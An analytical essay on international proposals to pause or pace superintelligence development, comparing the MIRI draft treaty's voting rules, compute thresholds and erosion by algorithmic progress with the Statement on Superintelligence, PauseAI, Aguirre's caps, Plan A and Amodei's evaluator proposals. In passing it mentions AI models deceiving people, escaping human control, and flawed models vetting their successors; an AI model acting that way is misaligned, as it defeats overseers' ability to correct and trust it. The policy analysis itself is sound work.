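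Consensus gives no protection when both governments want to loosen the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 20% chance of wanting this in any given year. If the two chances were independent, both would want it in 4% of years, and the chance of this happening at least once during a 20-year halt would be about 56%. The two governments would probably coincide more often than that, because rumours of a secret project in a third country, or news of a promising medical model just above the limit, would reach Washington and Beijing at about the same time.

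A single government can also use its veto to keep the rules lax. If the technical body discovered that developers could get dangerous abilities from runs of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the Director-General could lower the threshold at once under the emergency rule, but only for thirty days without the Council's approval. A government whose companies were about to start such runs could keep the lower threshold from lasting longer by withholding its approval.

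The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could order the same reduction again on the thirty-first day. If so, repeated orders could keep the lower limit in place for years, since the objecting government could not recall the Director-General on its own. That government could argue that its general veto over the technical body applies to emergency orders too, even within the first thirty days, but the articles also support the opposite view.

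Raising the limit for thirty days could also do lasting damage. A Director-General who feared that a country outside the coalition was about to build superintelligence might raise it as an emergency measure, so that members could train a model for defence. If a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 12 days, a developer could finish two before the permission expired, and would still have the models afterwards. The American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve the runs, which may be a better safeguard than the 30-day expiry.

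A worried government could also use its inspectors to tighten the rules alone. If China or the United States told its inspectors never to sign, nobody could legally train above 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the official limit. The threat of retaliation might discourage both. Inspectors could not block training below 10²² FLOP, because the draft requires no approval there.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

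The drafters take their threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Over five years, that rate compounds to a factor of 243 (3⁵). If the research ban failed completely and nobody changed the Strict Threshold, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then achieve what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. By the first review conference, the limit would effectively have loosened 27-fold.

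For runs above 10²² FLOP, the whitelist should slow this down, because developers could not use a new technique until the technical body had listed it. But adding techniques to the list becomes another way to loosen the ban. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with cutting the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Approving an equally good invention would have about the same effect as raising the Strict Threshold to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and outsiders who watched only the official threshold would miss it.

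Developers need not report runs below 10²² FLOP, and the whitelist does not apply to them. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a run just under that limit would match one that used 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. That is more than twice the Strict Threshold and close to the draft's figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Sixteen H100s, the most that can be kept together outside a monitored data centre, could complete the run in about a week. Using banned methods would still be illegal, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing.

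These results depend heavily on the yearly rate. The drafters kept the threefold figure in the version of the paper they presented at a 2026 conference. The table also covers slower and faster progress, and its first row could represent a research ban that mostly works.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Loosening of a fixed limit after five years | Years until a 10²² FLOP run matches 10²⁴ at the start |
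|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8 times | 11.4 |
| 2 times | 32 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 4 times | 1,024 times | 3.3 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit would loosen more than 3,000-fold in 20 years. The drafters worry more about a sudden invention than about the steady trend, because one could come with little warning to governments. They add that other ways of building AI might need far less compute than current methods. In any of these cases, the two governments would have to agree to lower the limits, perhaps repeatedly, while each could gain from letting its own companies take advantage of the looser limits.

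Lower limits would eventually become impractical. The drafters chose the 16-chip limit partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find, and they think monitoring consumer computers would be undesirable and doubt it is possible. They accept a ban on research, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea, because they see no other way to keep the limits at a level inspectors can check.

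### Why only two governments

The case for limiting the Council to the United States and China is that no agreement can work without them, and each would presumably refuse to let other countries outvote it on a matter of national survival. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

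The drafters also want governments to be able to change the agreement quickly, which they think is easiest when few have to consent. If each Council member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a necessary reduction in the limit, two members would both support it 64% of the time, and five members would all support it only 33% of the time. Extra members would also make it harder to loosen the limit, so a larger council would protect better against a bad exit but worse against erosion of the limit.

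The technical body must pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments. Each government also runs its own verification with its own intelligence services, so neither has to rely on the Council's word that the other is complying. More countries can join the Council later, and the drafters expect powerful ones to negotiate for seats.

The most obvious objection is that two governments could rewrite the rules for everyone else. Those rules cover more than training limits. The Council must approve, by consensus, any sale of AI chipmaking equipment between members, so a Dutch company could not ship a machine to South Korea if China objected. The Council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, which would have no seat on the Council and would probably not be a party to the agreement, since the drafters suggest that it declare itself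 bound by the agreement's principles, as it has with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The two governments also have the most to gain from lifting the ban, because most of the leading AI companies are theirs. Countries with no such companies would share the danger if the decision was wrong, yet they would have no vote and might not see the evidence, since the technical body may give the parties only a summary of its test results. The drafters answer the criticism that their plan could encourage authoritarianism by listing multilateral controls and transparency among the safeguards, but the Council offers little of either to anyone outside it.

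The coalition also could not easily rule against its two leading members. The Council decides whether a country has violated the agreement, so either of them could presumably block a finding against itself, as it could block an inspection of its own sites. The drafters would probably answer that no committee vote could restrain either power anyway, and that each is restrained by knowing that the other is watching and might act. That seems right about enforcement, but it does not explain how the two would reach a sound judgement about the safety of superintelligence, where spying on each other would be of limited use.

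The United States or China could also use its veto to gain leverage in unrelated disputes. If the four lifting conditions were met and the United States wanted to go ahead, China could withhold its consent until it won concessions on tariffs or Taiwan, and the United States could do the same to China. Neither would have to give a scientific reason for refusing.

Two-state control therefore makes more sense for starting the ban than for ending it. The veto assures each government that its rival cannot change the rules alone, and both need that assurance to stop racing. But releasing a superintelligence would affect every country, and the argument about speed is weaker for a decision that nobody should rush. The agreement could have kept the veto for thresholds and inspections and required wider consent for lifting the ban, but Article XIV uses the same two votes for every amendment.

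### How the terms changed between versions

An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a much broader council. It comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the November draft reuses much of its wording. The duration and withdrawal rules are nearly the same, but the voting rules differ.

| Question | Website draft | November 2025 draft |
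|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Executive Council? | 15 states, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| What does a higher training limit need? | A majority of Council members present and voting | No veto from either government |
| What does a carve-out need? | Two-thirds of the Council | No veto from either government |
| What does an amendment need? | No objection from any party | Consensus of the Council |
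| What does a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need? | Approval, which the agency gives by default if it does not reply within 30 days | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

The website rules would have made it easier to raise the threshold for everyone than to grant a single project a carve-out. A carve-out needed ten votes out of fifteen, while a higher threshold needed eight if everyone voted, or only six at a meeting with the minimum attendance of ten. The increase could have passed even if the United States and China both voted against it. A government one vote short of a carve-out could have asked for a higher threshold instead.

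Ending the whole ban was far harder under the website rules. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets any state block an amendment, so one state could have kept Article I's prohibition on superintelligence even if every other government wanted to end it. The November draft lets two governments amend Article I if they accept that permitting superintelligence is consistent with the agreement's purposes. For the compute limits, however, the change gave the United States and China a protection they had lacked.

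The ban on research became narrower. The website text restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capabilities or efficiency. The November text covers improvements to general-purpose training that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. Twelve improvements of 10% each would together cut the compute needed about threefold, which is a year's progress at the historical rate. A researcher could plausibly argue that none of them was dramatic. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make training more efficient, which is broader than the clause they drafted. The technical body could close the gap by redefining the restricted categories, unless one of the two governments vetoed the change.

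The November articles also drop the funding for safety research. The website draft lets member states contribute voluntarily to research on alignment and on understanding how models work. The November budget clause mentions only the dues that Council members pay, although two of the four lifting conditions depend on alignment research succeeding.

The shorter 2026 conference paper by Scher and colleagues keeps the same thresholds, two founding members and lifting conditions. It also cites a public statement from late 2025 that called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and it presents the agreement as one form such a prohibition could take. However, it adds no role for scientists or the public to the Council's procedures. The fifteen articles are in an online appendix, so delegates who read only the conference paper would have seen the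 lifting conditions without learning that the articles omit them.

MIRI's May 2026 summary covers all fifteen articles but omits the conditions for lifting the halt. It describes the halt as time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, but doesn't explain how anyone would know the research had succeeded. It also describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. In the original paper, the drafters expected that other powerful states might join.

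## Public calls that state a condition but name no judge

The MIRI team's proposal has fifteen binding articles, but its conditions for lifting the ban are not in them. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the team cites, includes lifting conditions without any binding articles. Others have made similar calls since 2023, and a few said more about who might decide.

### One sentence, two conditions

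The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology, launched the Statement in October 2025. In a single sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should stay in place until two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", while the second is "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed early signatories from across American politics, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed.

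The sentence sets minimum conditions for lifting the ban. A government that accepted them could not lift the ban until both were met, but could keep it in place after that, perhaps because it feared mass unemployment. The words "it will be done safely" cover the builders as well as their methods. Scientists might agree that a control technique works and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it properly.

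The scope of the ban depends on which definition a government uses. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the campaign's definition of superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The phrase in the institute's press release is "most cognitive tasks". An AI that outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would be banned under the press release's definition but allowed under the campaign's. An official who switched from the press release's definition to the campaign's would loosen the ban without any consensus or buy-in.

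Hardin identifies nobody who would establish either condition, and the signatories' comments imply different answers. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", including through misuse. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, would hold the technology back until "developers and their funders" know that it cannot escape human control, leaving the judgement to them. Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On his reading, a regulator could lift the prohibition one system at a time by granting licences. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that, by definition, people could neither understand nor control superintelligence. If so, scientists could never truthfully certify it.

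### Measuring scientific consensus

A survey of researchers is the most obvious way to test for broad agreement on safety. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That result falls far short of broad agreement, but a government that wanted to lift the ban could report it as showing that most researchers put the risk below 10%. The survey is also three years old, so it gives little evidence of what researchers think of the systems of 2026.

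Researchers who agree that AI poses a serious problem can still disagree about the size of the risk. *Theory of Change*, a strategy page from PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt, reports that 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important. Even researchers who give similar estimates of the risk can disagree about what to do. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, which is within the 10% to 25% range given by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Bengio signed a call for prohibition, while Amodei's company builds frontier models. A useful survey would have to ask whether a particular project should go ahead under particular safeguards.

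A vote would also need a pass mark and a list of voters. Suppose that AI companies employ 40% of the eligible researchers and that all of these vote to proceed. If the pass mark is 90%, about 83% of the other researchers must agree. If a simple majority is enough, just over one in six of them must agree, and the ban could end against the wishes of most researchers outside the companies.

Governments could instead commission a report and approve its wording line by line, as they do with the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. That would produce a dated text that every participating state had accepted. But if approval needs consensus, any government could block the sentence declaring superintelligence safe, whatever the scientists thought.

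An academy of sciences is the simplest option to run because it has a fixed membership and could vote on a set day. But most of its members work in other fields, and the American and Chinese academies might reach opposite answers. A survey has the advantage of counting dissenters, whom an approved report or a passed motion can hide.

How many dissenters are too many depends on how "broad" is interpreted. In answers about its earlier pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that it did not think "full consensus on all the difficult issues" was possible. It was explaining why the letter's signatories disagreed, but the same would be true of any larger group of scientists asked about superintelligence.

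### Measuring public buy-in

The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. A commenter on plex's (2025) forum post of the text, *Statement on Superintelligence*, described the 64% as wanting superhuman AI to wait "until it is proven". But a respondent might accept scientific agreement as the test without expecting proof.

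Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure appears to be the share of respondents who did not choose the status quo, which would include people with no opinion. A company could use the same method to claim 70% support for a project that 30% of people opposed in a poll.

The 64% result also makes it unclear whether the second condition adds anything. People who want to wait for scientific agreement may drop their objection once it arrives, so the public's consent would follow almost automatically from the scientists'. To give the public a separate say, a pollster would also have to ask about matters such as who would own the system and what they would use it for. The Statement also leaves open which public counts, and Americans make up less than a twentieth of the world's population.

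Polls also go out of date. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) cited polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. An extract from the April 2026 version, eighteen months later, gives the same range, although many people had used far more capable AI by then.

A vote in parliament would give a definite answer and make named people responsible for it. But legislators also look to the public before they vote. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes describe a Brussels conference where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position but asked for more public support. They add that representatives judge letters from voters mainly by how many arrive and how committed the writers are. A parliamentary vote on lifting the ban might therefore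 reflect which side had organised better.

A referendum would bypass the legislators, but the United States has no procedure for a national one. A single yes-or-no question would also force voters to give one answer on safety, jobs and ownership together.

Companies could try to influence the result whichever method governments chose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, recalled hearing colleagues there say, "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would not let the company build it. Advertising is a normal way to win consent for a product, but for a decision that no one can undo, governments would want some check on whether the public had also heard from doubters.

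### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The letter called for a pause of at least six months, during which the laboratories and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols, audited by outside experts. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If every laboratory had stopped on the day of the letter, the six months would have ended on 22 September 2023. If the protocols had been unfinished by then, a company could have argued that the pause was over, and an auditor that it should continue until they were finished.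 The words "at least" support the auditor's reading, but the letter gave auditors no power to extend the pause.

The standard of proof is also not entirely clear. The letter supports "beyond a reasonable doubt" by citing principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which say AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a looser test. A car can meet it even though some of its drivers will die in it, but nobody could call that car safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A laboratory that wanted to resume training would have preferred the OECD test.

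The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, but it did not say how long the moratorium should last. No leading company announced a pause in response and no government imposed one, so nobody had to decide whether the conditions for resuming had been met. Thezvi, who declined to sign, complains that opponents have since used the letter to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

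### PauseAI's agency and its vetoes

PauseAI wants a halt until people can build frontier AI safely and under democratic control, and unlike the Future of Life Institute, it proposes a body to run the halt. Under its 2024 text, every UN member state would sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the IAEA. Training runs above a certain size would need the agency's approval, and PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). General systems with more than 10¹² parameters, or trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, would be allowed only if developers could guarantee their safety.

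Presumably the agency would judge the guarantee, but PauseAI does not say who would sit on it, how they would vote or what test they would apply. PauseAI is clearer about the default, accepting that alignment may be unsolvable and writing that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". Nobody is likely to prove that the problem is unsolvable, so in practice the agency would keep refusing requests for as long as developers failed to meet the standard.

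The conditions for training and deployment are hard to satisfy together. Training requires guaranteed safety, while deployment requires that "no dangerous capabilities are present". A superintelligence would have dangerous capabilities however well it behaved, so the agency could approve training a provably obedient one and then have to forbid its use.

Later versions focus more on vetoes. PauseAI (2025) asked for a treaty-making process "impervious to vetoes by any single country", while also calling US and Chinese involvement crucial. If a treaty without China is useless, China has a veto whatever the formal rules are. In PauseAI (2026), as quoted in a third-party database, a sufficiently large coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for example because they objected to the instructions it would follow or the values built into it.

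That clause separates consent from safety and sets a procedure for deciding consent. Its effect depends on how large the coalition must be and how states are counted. If a third of the 193 UN members were enough, the 65 smallest, with about 1% of the world's people, could block a system. If the coalition had to represent a third of the world's population, India and China could block one by themselves.

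### Who may lift Aguirre's compute cap

Some months before the Statement, Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a fuller scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). It would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, and cap the speed at which a model could run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system over either cap would be illegal, so a developer who exceeded both would need both raised.

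Aguirre assigns the power to loosen these restrictions in several places, and the holder is not always the same.

| Restriction | Who could loosen it | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| First American pause on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | US executive branch | Other countries decline to take similar steps |
| Caps set by each country that hosts AI systems | That country | "As appropriate" |
| Caps under an international agreement | A new agency, in discussion with the signatories | "Deemed safe and advisable", at the level of, say, provable safety guarantees |
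| AGI below both caps | National authorities | An approved safety and security plan before training, and a safety case before deployment |

The American pause could therefore end for a reason unrelated to safety. Aguirre presumably includes that option to press other governments to pause too, but if they refused, the United States would have to choose between pausing alone and letting its companies resume.

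For the later, international stage, he writes that the agency "agrees on computation limitations" through discussion with the signatories, which would include the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips. He gives no voting rule for the agency or the signatories. A table in an appendix prohibits models above the caps until an "international agreed lift", which suggests that governments would have to consent. His account of the agency, however, suggests that it could raise the limit itself after consulting them. In the main essay, he leaves the decision to build more sovereign AI to "humanity as a whole" after a global dialogue, for which he names no organiser.

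He is more precise about evidence. He defines a guarantee as the probability of some event together with a reason to believe that probability. He hopes that mathematicians and engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI system has a given property, for example that a human can shut it down. They can already do this for short programs and simple properties. He does not choose how low the probability must be.

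He also does not expect anyone to reach it for superintelligence soon. Aguirre compares a person trying to control such a system to a fern trying to run General Motors. He thinks it is close to a mathematical fact that such control is impossible, though he leaves open that a system built by entirely different methods might have provable safety properties. He also allows another exit, in which people decide that machines would run the world better and treat them well. Taking that exit would breach the Statement, because its signatories require superintelligence to be controllable as well as safe. Aguirre notes that the essay gives his own opinions, not the institute's official position, so readers cannot simply treat the agency he proposes as the judge missing from the Statement.

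A change in how compute is counted could also loosen the caps without changing their official values. Aguirre would have a standards organisation, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define how developers count compute. Under his proposal, a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, carries the larger model's training compute as well as its own. If a company used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the large model and 2 × 10²⁶ on the distilled one, the distilled model's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁷, which is over the 10²⁷ cap, so it would be illegal. If a revised standard ignored the larger model's compute, the total would be 2 × 10²⁶ and the distilled model would be legal.

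Better algorithms would also loosen these caps, as they would those in the MIRI draft. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a run just under 10²⁷ FLOP in five years would match one of nearly 10²⁹ FLOP today. If such a run produced AGI, a national authority could approve it without an international decision, unless the agency had lowered the cap in time.

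### For and against a vague condition

The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the Statement as soon as it appeared. He argued, as Thezvi reports, that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because preventing superintelligence everywhere would require a global body with enormous power. Ball would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but the condition, which he paraphrased as "until proven safe", worried him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

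The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent as a first step that lets people discover how many others share a concern before anyone drafts a plan. Tegmark similarly argued that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that legislators supplied the definitions later. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

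The analogy has another weakness. Campaigners against child labour did not ask for a ban that would end when experts agreed factories were safe for children, so legislators only had to define what was forbidden. Under the Statement, legislators would also have to decide who can end the ban, and the governments with the strongest reasons to end it early may do much of the drafting.

A short text seems easier to sign. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead three of the largest AI laboratories, all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but did not ask for any particular law. The Future of Life Institute's website lists 134,015 signatures for the 2025 Statement and 31,810 for the much longer pause letter. The counts are not strictly comparable, because people could also sign the Statement through the campaign site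 Eko, which plex thought carried out fewer checks.

Da Rui and Fournes defend brevity as organisers, writing that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". Their group leaves most policy drafting to organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI. They list five requirements for reaching a pause, including a public mandate, agreement among elites and a ready-to-use technical framework. They aim for a treaty with a standing body to enforce it, and their plan does not extend to an exit procedure. If they succeed, an organised constituency in many countries will also have experience of defending the pause, and its members would probably want a say in whether the conditions for ending it had been met.

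One of thezvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to block AI more or less forever. Thezvi does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept a very low risk instead, and would expect anyone who wants to build one to make the case first.

A government determined to lift its ban could also appoint a panel of sympathetic scientists, publish a favourable poll and announce that both conditions had been met. Other governments would have no agreed procedure for disputing the claim. They could keep their own bans, but the first country's developers would already be training.

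## The 2026 slowdown plans and the pauses companies ended themselves

The slowdown plans of 2026 would let AI keep improving at a controlled pace, so someone would have to approve each further step. A government that accepted the Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only once.

If a regulator doubled a training limit once a year, the limit would be 1,024 times higher after ten years. Officials who would refuse a thousandfold increase might approve all ten doublings, because each looks modest compared with the last. Raising the limit in steps does let them study each generation of models before allowing the next, and stop partway. But each decision is also another chance to make a mistake. If the regulator had an independent 3% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous step each time, it would have about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in ten steps.

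The default also applies at every step, so a regulator that cannot decide will either hold back each new model or let it through.

### Plan A and superintelligence in 2040

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *AI 2040*). In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without action by the American and Chinese governments. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries scale up slowly, over perhaps a decade. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes the stages.

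| Period | Limits on AI | What changes by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Developers stop work on new models, and people keep using existing ones | Most countries join a consortium by 2030 |
| 2030–2035 | Capability stays at the level of top human experts while use spreads in stages | AI and robots do most of the economy's work |
| 2035–2039 | The same cap stays in place | Researchers can reliably train honest, altruistic AI and verify that it is safe |
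| From 2040 | Governments loosen the rules and AI advances to superintelligence | AI systems check each new generation |

The slowdown therefore has at least two conventional exits, because someone must end the 2029 freeze and someone must remove the expert-level cap in 2040. Removing the cap is the same decision that a ban on superintelligence would require, except that governments would make it after years of living with expert-level AI.

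Authority over the steps would start with the two governments. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal under which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier development, so that each can take its time without fearing that the other will race ahead. If "jointly" means that both must approve an increase, each has a veto, as in the MIRI draft, though the consortium's other members might want a vote too. Axios does not report who would approve each increase, and ITmedia reports that the 2040 loosening depends on confirmed safety but does not name who confirms it. A separate supplement to the scenario, *Capability Scaling Strategy*, covers the pace of development.

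The 2026 slowdown plans are more specific about the evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups could check their work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* site adds that all AI research would be public and that dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. This would do much to solve the builder-as-judge problem, since rival scientists could repeat an experiment that MAGIC would have kept secret. Without the weights, however, outsiders could not examine a particular model unless its developer gave them access. They would have to check its training records or build a similar model.

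After 2040, some of the evidence would come from AI. Each model that passed the tests would help examine its successor. That might be the only way to assess systems that people no longer understand, but an undetected flaw in the first model could be passed on to all the later ones.

Publishing the research also has a downside. On the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* launch post, a commenter warned that researchers who share ideas freely might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and he wanted governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge. An author replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. A further objection to secrecy in the discussion was that if only the US and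 Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly, and neither could verify that the other was keeping to the agreed step.

If the two governments disagreed about an increase and both stayed in the deal, the cap would presumably remain where it was. A government that went ahead anyway would risk losing its data centres. The scenario has humanity deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear deterrence, which implies that each side could destroy the other's AI hardware. One commenter read the scenario to mean that the treaty would eventually fall apart and the race would resume. On that reading, the slowdown helps only if alignment research gets far enough ahead before the deal fails. The scenario also has a supplement on this, *Deal Decline*.

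Rodriguez and Cox say in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo that the plan keeps "the whole thing reversible", but the scenario's economics would make reversal difficult. By 2035 AI replaces about 85% of human labour, the economy roughly doubles each year, and the US government pays every American a dividend of around $1 million a year from AI and robots. A government could still lower the cap or shut down a dangerous model, but it would be asking voters to give up most of their income.

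Reviewers mostly doubted that governments would behave as the scenario requires. The reviewer in Semafor's *View* compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, places the narrative halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. A scenario can describe two governments agreeing that AI is safe, but a treaty's exit procedure must also cover what happens if they disagree.

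The document also includes a longer halt, Plan S, as an option. In the comments, one author called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they urged the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

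According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted governments to have tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The request does not itself start a slowdown, so it needs no approver, lifting condition or voting rule. Somebody would need all three once a government used the tools, and would first have to decide that a slowdown was necessary.

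This is easier to sign than a pause, and people who disagree about whether a pause is needed can both support it. It also postpones that argument until a time when companies may be close to automating their own research and have the most to lose by stopping.

IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. It recommends using existing institutions. The US government would use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes would collaborate on technical methods. The guidelines could specify when a developer should slow down, but no institute would gain the power to require this.

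### Evaluators who may report but not block

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and third parties confirm that they have. It does not mean halting training.

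He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn plenty from the models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He gave a reason to slow down and a rough duration, but he did not name a result that would show the time had been used well.

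As Amodei describes the job, evaluators are not allowed to block a training run or a release, although "confirm" could suggest that they are. They verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how well the models and the training process are aligned. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but American bank examiners belong to agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. An embedded evaluator who objected to the next training run could only tell the company, and perhaps the public.

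How much an evaluator can tell the public depends on its contract. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has had six staff working inside Anthropic since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly challenge these redactions without revealing what was removed. Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged documents remain off limits.

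Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. A company that doubted an evaluator's judgement could start it there, and Anthropic decides who moves up. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

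thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment to embedded evaluators but complained that the companies had not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the arrangement as a whole. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and noted that the man proposing to set the pace ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

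OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, a company could slow its releases while its internal models improved as fast as ever.

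### Giving an agency the power to stop

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined legislation that would give the state some of the power to stop a company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block the release, training or internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei proposed no figures. He preferred such thresholds to a cap on compute.

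To slow AI that builds AI, he proposed a waiting period. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except in safety work, and the agency could extend the wait.

Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four model generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a 14-day wait (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), which would allow 26. The rule applies only to models that are much more capable than their predecessors, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in smaller steps, unless the agency counted those steps together.

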